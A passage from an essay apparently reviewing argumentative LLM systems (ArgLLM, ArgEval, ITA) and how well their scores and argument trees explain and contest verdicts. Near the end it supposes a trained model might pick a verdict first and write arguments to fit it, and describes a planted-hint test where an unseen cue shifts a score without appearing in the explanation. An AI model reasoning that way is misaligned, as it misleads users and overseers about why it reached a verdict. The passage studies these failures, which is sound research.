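Freedman and colleagues prove two guarantees about changes to an ArgLLM's arguments. If a user raises the score of an argument for the claim, the claim's strength can't fall, and if a user raises the score of an argument against the claim, the claim's strength can't rise. The same holds for adding an argument. An argument that attacks an attacker counts as an argument for the claim. In one of their examples, a user notices a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict from "false" to "true".

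However, the guarantees allow a change in an argument's strength to have no effect. If one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, the combined strength is 1 regardless of the others, so correcting them changes nothing. Another formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies a stricter guarantee that rules this out, and it was almost as accurate in tests.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Its example claim is that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. The application shows the arguments as a tree, and users can change scores with a slider, add supporting or attacking arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. They can also type an objection into a chat, which the program adds to the tree as an argument. Trees are limited to two levels below the claim to avoid overwhelming users. The paper demonstrates the system but doesn't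 test whether users find mistakes by using it.

A correction in ArgLLM-App affects only the current case, so if the model misjudges the same argument in a later case, somebody has to correct it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, which was tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. ArgEval prepares its arguments before it receives any patient's details.

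1. A language model reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments.
2. For each treatment, it writes and scores arguments for and against. Each argument has a condition that determines which patients it covers. One argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general health.
3. When a patient's description arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts. A program removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment from the rest.

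Since all patients share the same arguments, a correction made for one patient carries over to others.

| What users can change | ArgLLM-App | ArgEval |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and arguments | Yes | Yes |
| The list of options | No, it handles one yes-or-no question at a time | Yes |
| The facts extracted about a case | No such step | Yes |
| The definitions of those facts | No such step | Yes |
| Who is affected by a change to an argument | The current case | Every case the argument covers |

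### One correction, many patients

To test this, Dejl and colleagues chose a version of ArgEval with moderate results and examined its recommendations for one elderly patient. It correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a longer course of radiotherapy, above a chemotherapy drug that was a possible treatment.

The arguments against the longer course correctly stated that elderly patients usually do better with the short one, but the arguments in favour outweighed them. The researchers adjusted the scores until the treatment fell just below 0.5. In the mistake about surgery, ArgEval had the right argument against operating, but the model didn't infer that the argument's condition applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. After the researchers reworded the definitions of two facts, the model extracted both correctly.

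The test set contained 360 invented patients and nine treatments, for a total of 3,240 recommendations. After the corrections, the share that matched the reference labels rose from 80% to 88%, a gain of about 250 matches.

The researchers could find the faulty step and repair it because the structure was readable. But in the surgery case, a doctor reading the patient's explanation wouldn't see the argument against surgery, because the program had removed it. To find the mistake, somebody had to look at the full set of arguments and ask why one hadn't applied.

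The size of the improvement is less informative about real patients. The researchers generated the 360 patients by combining a few values of age, sex, general health, tumour location and one genetic marker, so the same mistake recurs in a regular pattern and one correction fixes many cases. They also knew the right answer for the patient they corrected. If a doctor changed a score because of one unusual patient, the change would affect other patients just as widely, even if it was wrong.

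The measure is also lenient. It counts a score from 0.5 to 1 as matching "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 as matching "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 as matching "not recommended". If these ranges include their end points, a system that gave every treatment a score of exactly 0.5 would match every label. A second measure, which checks the ranking of the treatments, rose less, from 0.965 to 0.978 out of 1.

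A verdict that a user changes by contesting it may still be wrong. A user of ArgLLM-App can move a slider until the preferred verdict appears, much as the manager reran the search to get Ben into the laboratory. The formula computes the new score of 0.45 as faithfully as it computed the old score of 0.7, whether the user was correcting a mistake or aiming for a verdict chosen in advance.

### How stable are the scores?

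A verdict that depends on small differences between scores is only as reliable as those scores, and several experiments suggest that the scores depend heavily on how researchers obtain them.

Before their main tests, Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompts for writing and scoring arguments. With the model Mixtral and 200 claims about misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 56% to 77% across combinations when each claim started with a neutral score. The range narrowed to 69–79.5% when each claim started with the model's own confidence in it. The scoring prompt they chose includes an instruction to "err on the side of caution" and give moderate probabilities when unsure, so a score of 0.6 partly reflects an instruction that the user never sees.

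Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways of obtaining the scores. The simplest asks the model for a number. The other three generate several texts and measure how much they differ in meaning, on the theory that a confident model gives similar texts each time. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on the claims about misconceptions, with two arguments per claim. (One of the four methods doesn't work with this model.)

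| Scoring method | Claim starts at 0.5 | Claim starts at model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| LUQ | 61.0% | 78.0% |
| Eccentricity | 51.2% | 72.2% |

With a neutral start, the last method was barely better than guessing. Asking for a number gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 set-ups and was never significantly worse than the best method. This supports Freedman and colleagues' choice, although Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used fairly small models. The differences also shrink in the last column. A system can look robust because the starting score compensates for poor scores on the arguments.

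The 2026 paper on ITA tests whether an argument keeps its score when it is reworded without changing its meaning. When asked directly for scores, Qwen3-8B scored rephrased versions of the same argument with an average variance of 0.013, or a typical deviation of about 0.11. If the arguments for and against a claim score only 0.1 apart, rewording one of them could change the verdict.

Training reduced the variance to as little as 0.005. The researchers also checked how well the scores agreed with the order of arguments in sets of four, which GPT-5 had written from best to worst. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

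| How the system scores arguments | Correct verdicts | Agreement with the order of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.5% | 0.88 |
| Trained for correct verdicts | 67.7% | 0.71 |
| Also trained for order and consistency | 58.4% | 0.92 |

The trained scorers in this table learned from arguments by GPT-5. The most accurate scorer was the worst of the three at telling good arguments from bad ones. Its scores produce good verdicts when the formula combines them, but a user who reads 0.9 as "this is a strong argument" will sometimes be wrong. On a second set of claims, drawn from real fact-checks, the last two versions were about equally accurate, so the trade-off may not be general.

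### Faithful to the calculation

Freedman and colleagues argue that an ArgLLM's tree of arguments is an inherently faithful explanation, just as a decision tree's rules faithfully explain its decisions. Dejl and colleagues make the same claim for ArgEval. They are right about the calculation, because the verdict follows from the displayed scores by a known formula. Readers can check the verdict with a calculator, which they can't do with a chain of thought.

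But DF-QuAD calculates the verdict from only the scores and the connections between the arguments, not their text. If we replaced the argument about traditional remedies with a recipe and kept its score of 0.8, the verdict on milk and coughs would be the same. The text can affect the verdict only through the score, which a language model produces by a process nobody can follow. Freedman and colleagues object that Entailer depends on an opaque model, but their own system therefore does too.

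The explanation usually gives no reason for an argument's score. *MArgE* (2025), which combines arguments from several language models, prompts a model to label how persuasive each argument is, with the instruction "Do not explain your answer." A fixed table then converts the label to a number, such as 0.95 for "certain". Clancey had a similar difficulty with MYCIN's certainty factors, but he could ask the experts who had chosen them.

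Asking the model to justify its score wouldn't solve the problem, because the justification would be more free text, as open to doubt as any chain of thought. Training can also make it harder to tell where the arguments came from. In one version of ITA, training rewards the model when its arguments lead the formula to the correct verdict. This might teach the model to weigh the evidence well, or it might equally teach it to pick a verdict first and then write arguments that produce it, and the tree would look the same in both cases.

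The 2026 paper on ITA uses the more exact term "procedural faithfulness", meaning that the tree is faithful to the procedure that turned the scores into a verdict. Of the three things an explanation can be faithful to, the tree shows only the derivation. It does not show the reasons behind the scores or the search that found the arguments.

Even this guarantee disappears if a language model makes the final decision. Han and colleagues' other method, Qlt-Arg, checks claims against evidence from the web. In one example, the question is whether a very hot pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline describes a burn, but the text below it says that the tear came from vomiting. Qlt-Arg gives the text a higher credibility score than the headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the text attacks the headline and defeats it. The system then gives a language model all the evidence, including the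 defeated headline, along with the scores and a list of the accepted items. The model correctly answers "no", but it doesn't have to use the list. Because the arguments are now just part of the prompt, it is as uncertain whether they produced the answer as it is with a chain of thought.

Researchers could test the hidden part of an ArgLLM with the planted hints they already use to test chains of thought. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor believes the claim, and the model raises the supporting argument's score from 0.5 to 0.8. If the attacking argument's score is 0.6, the verdict changes from "false" to "true". The tree would show the new score and the correct calculation, but it would not mention the professor's belief.
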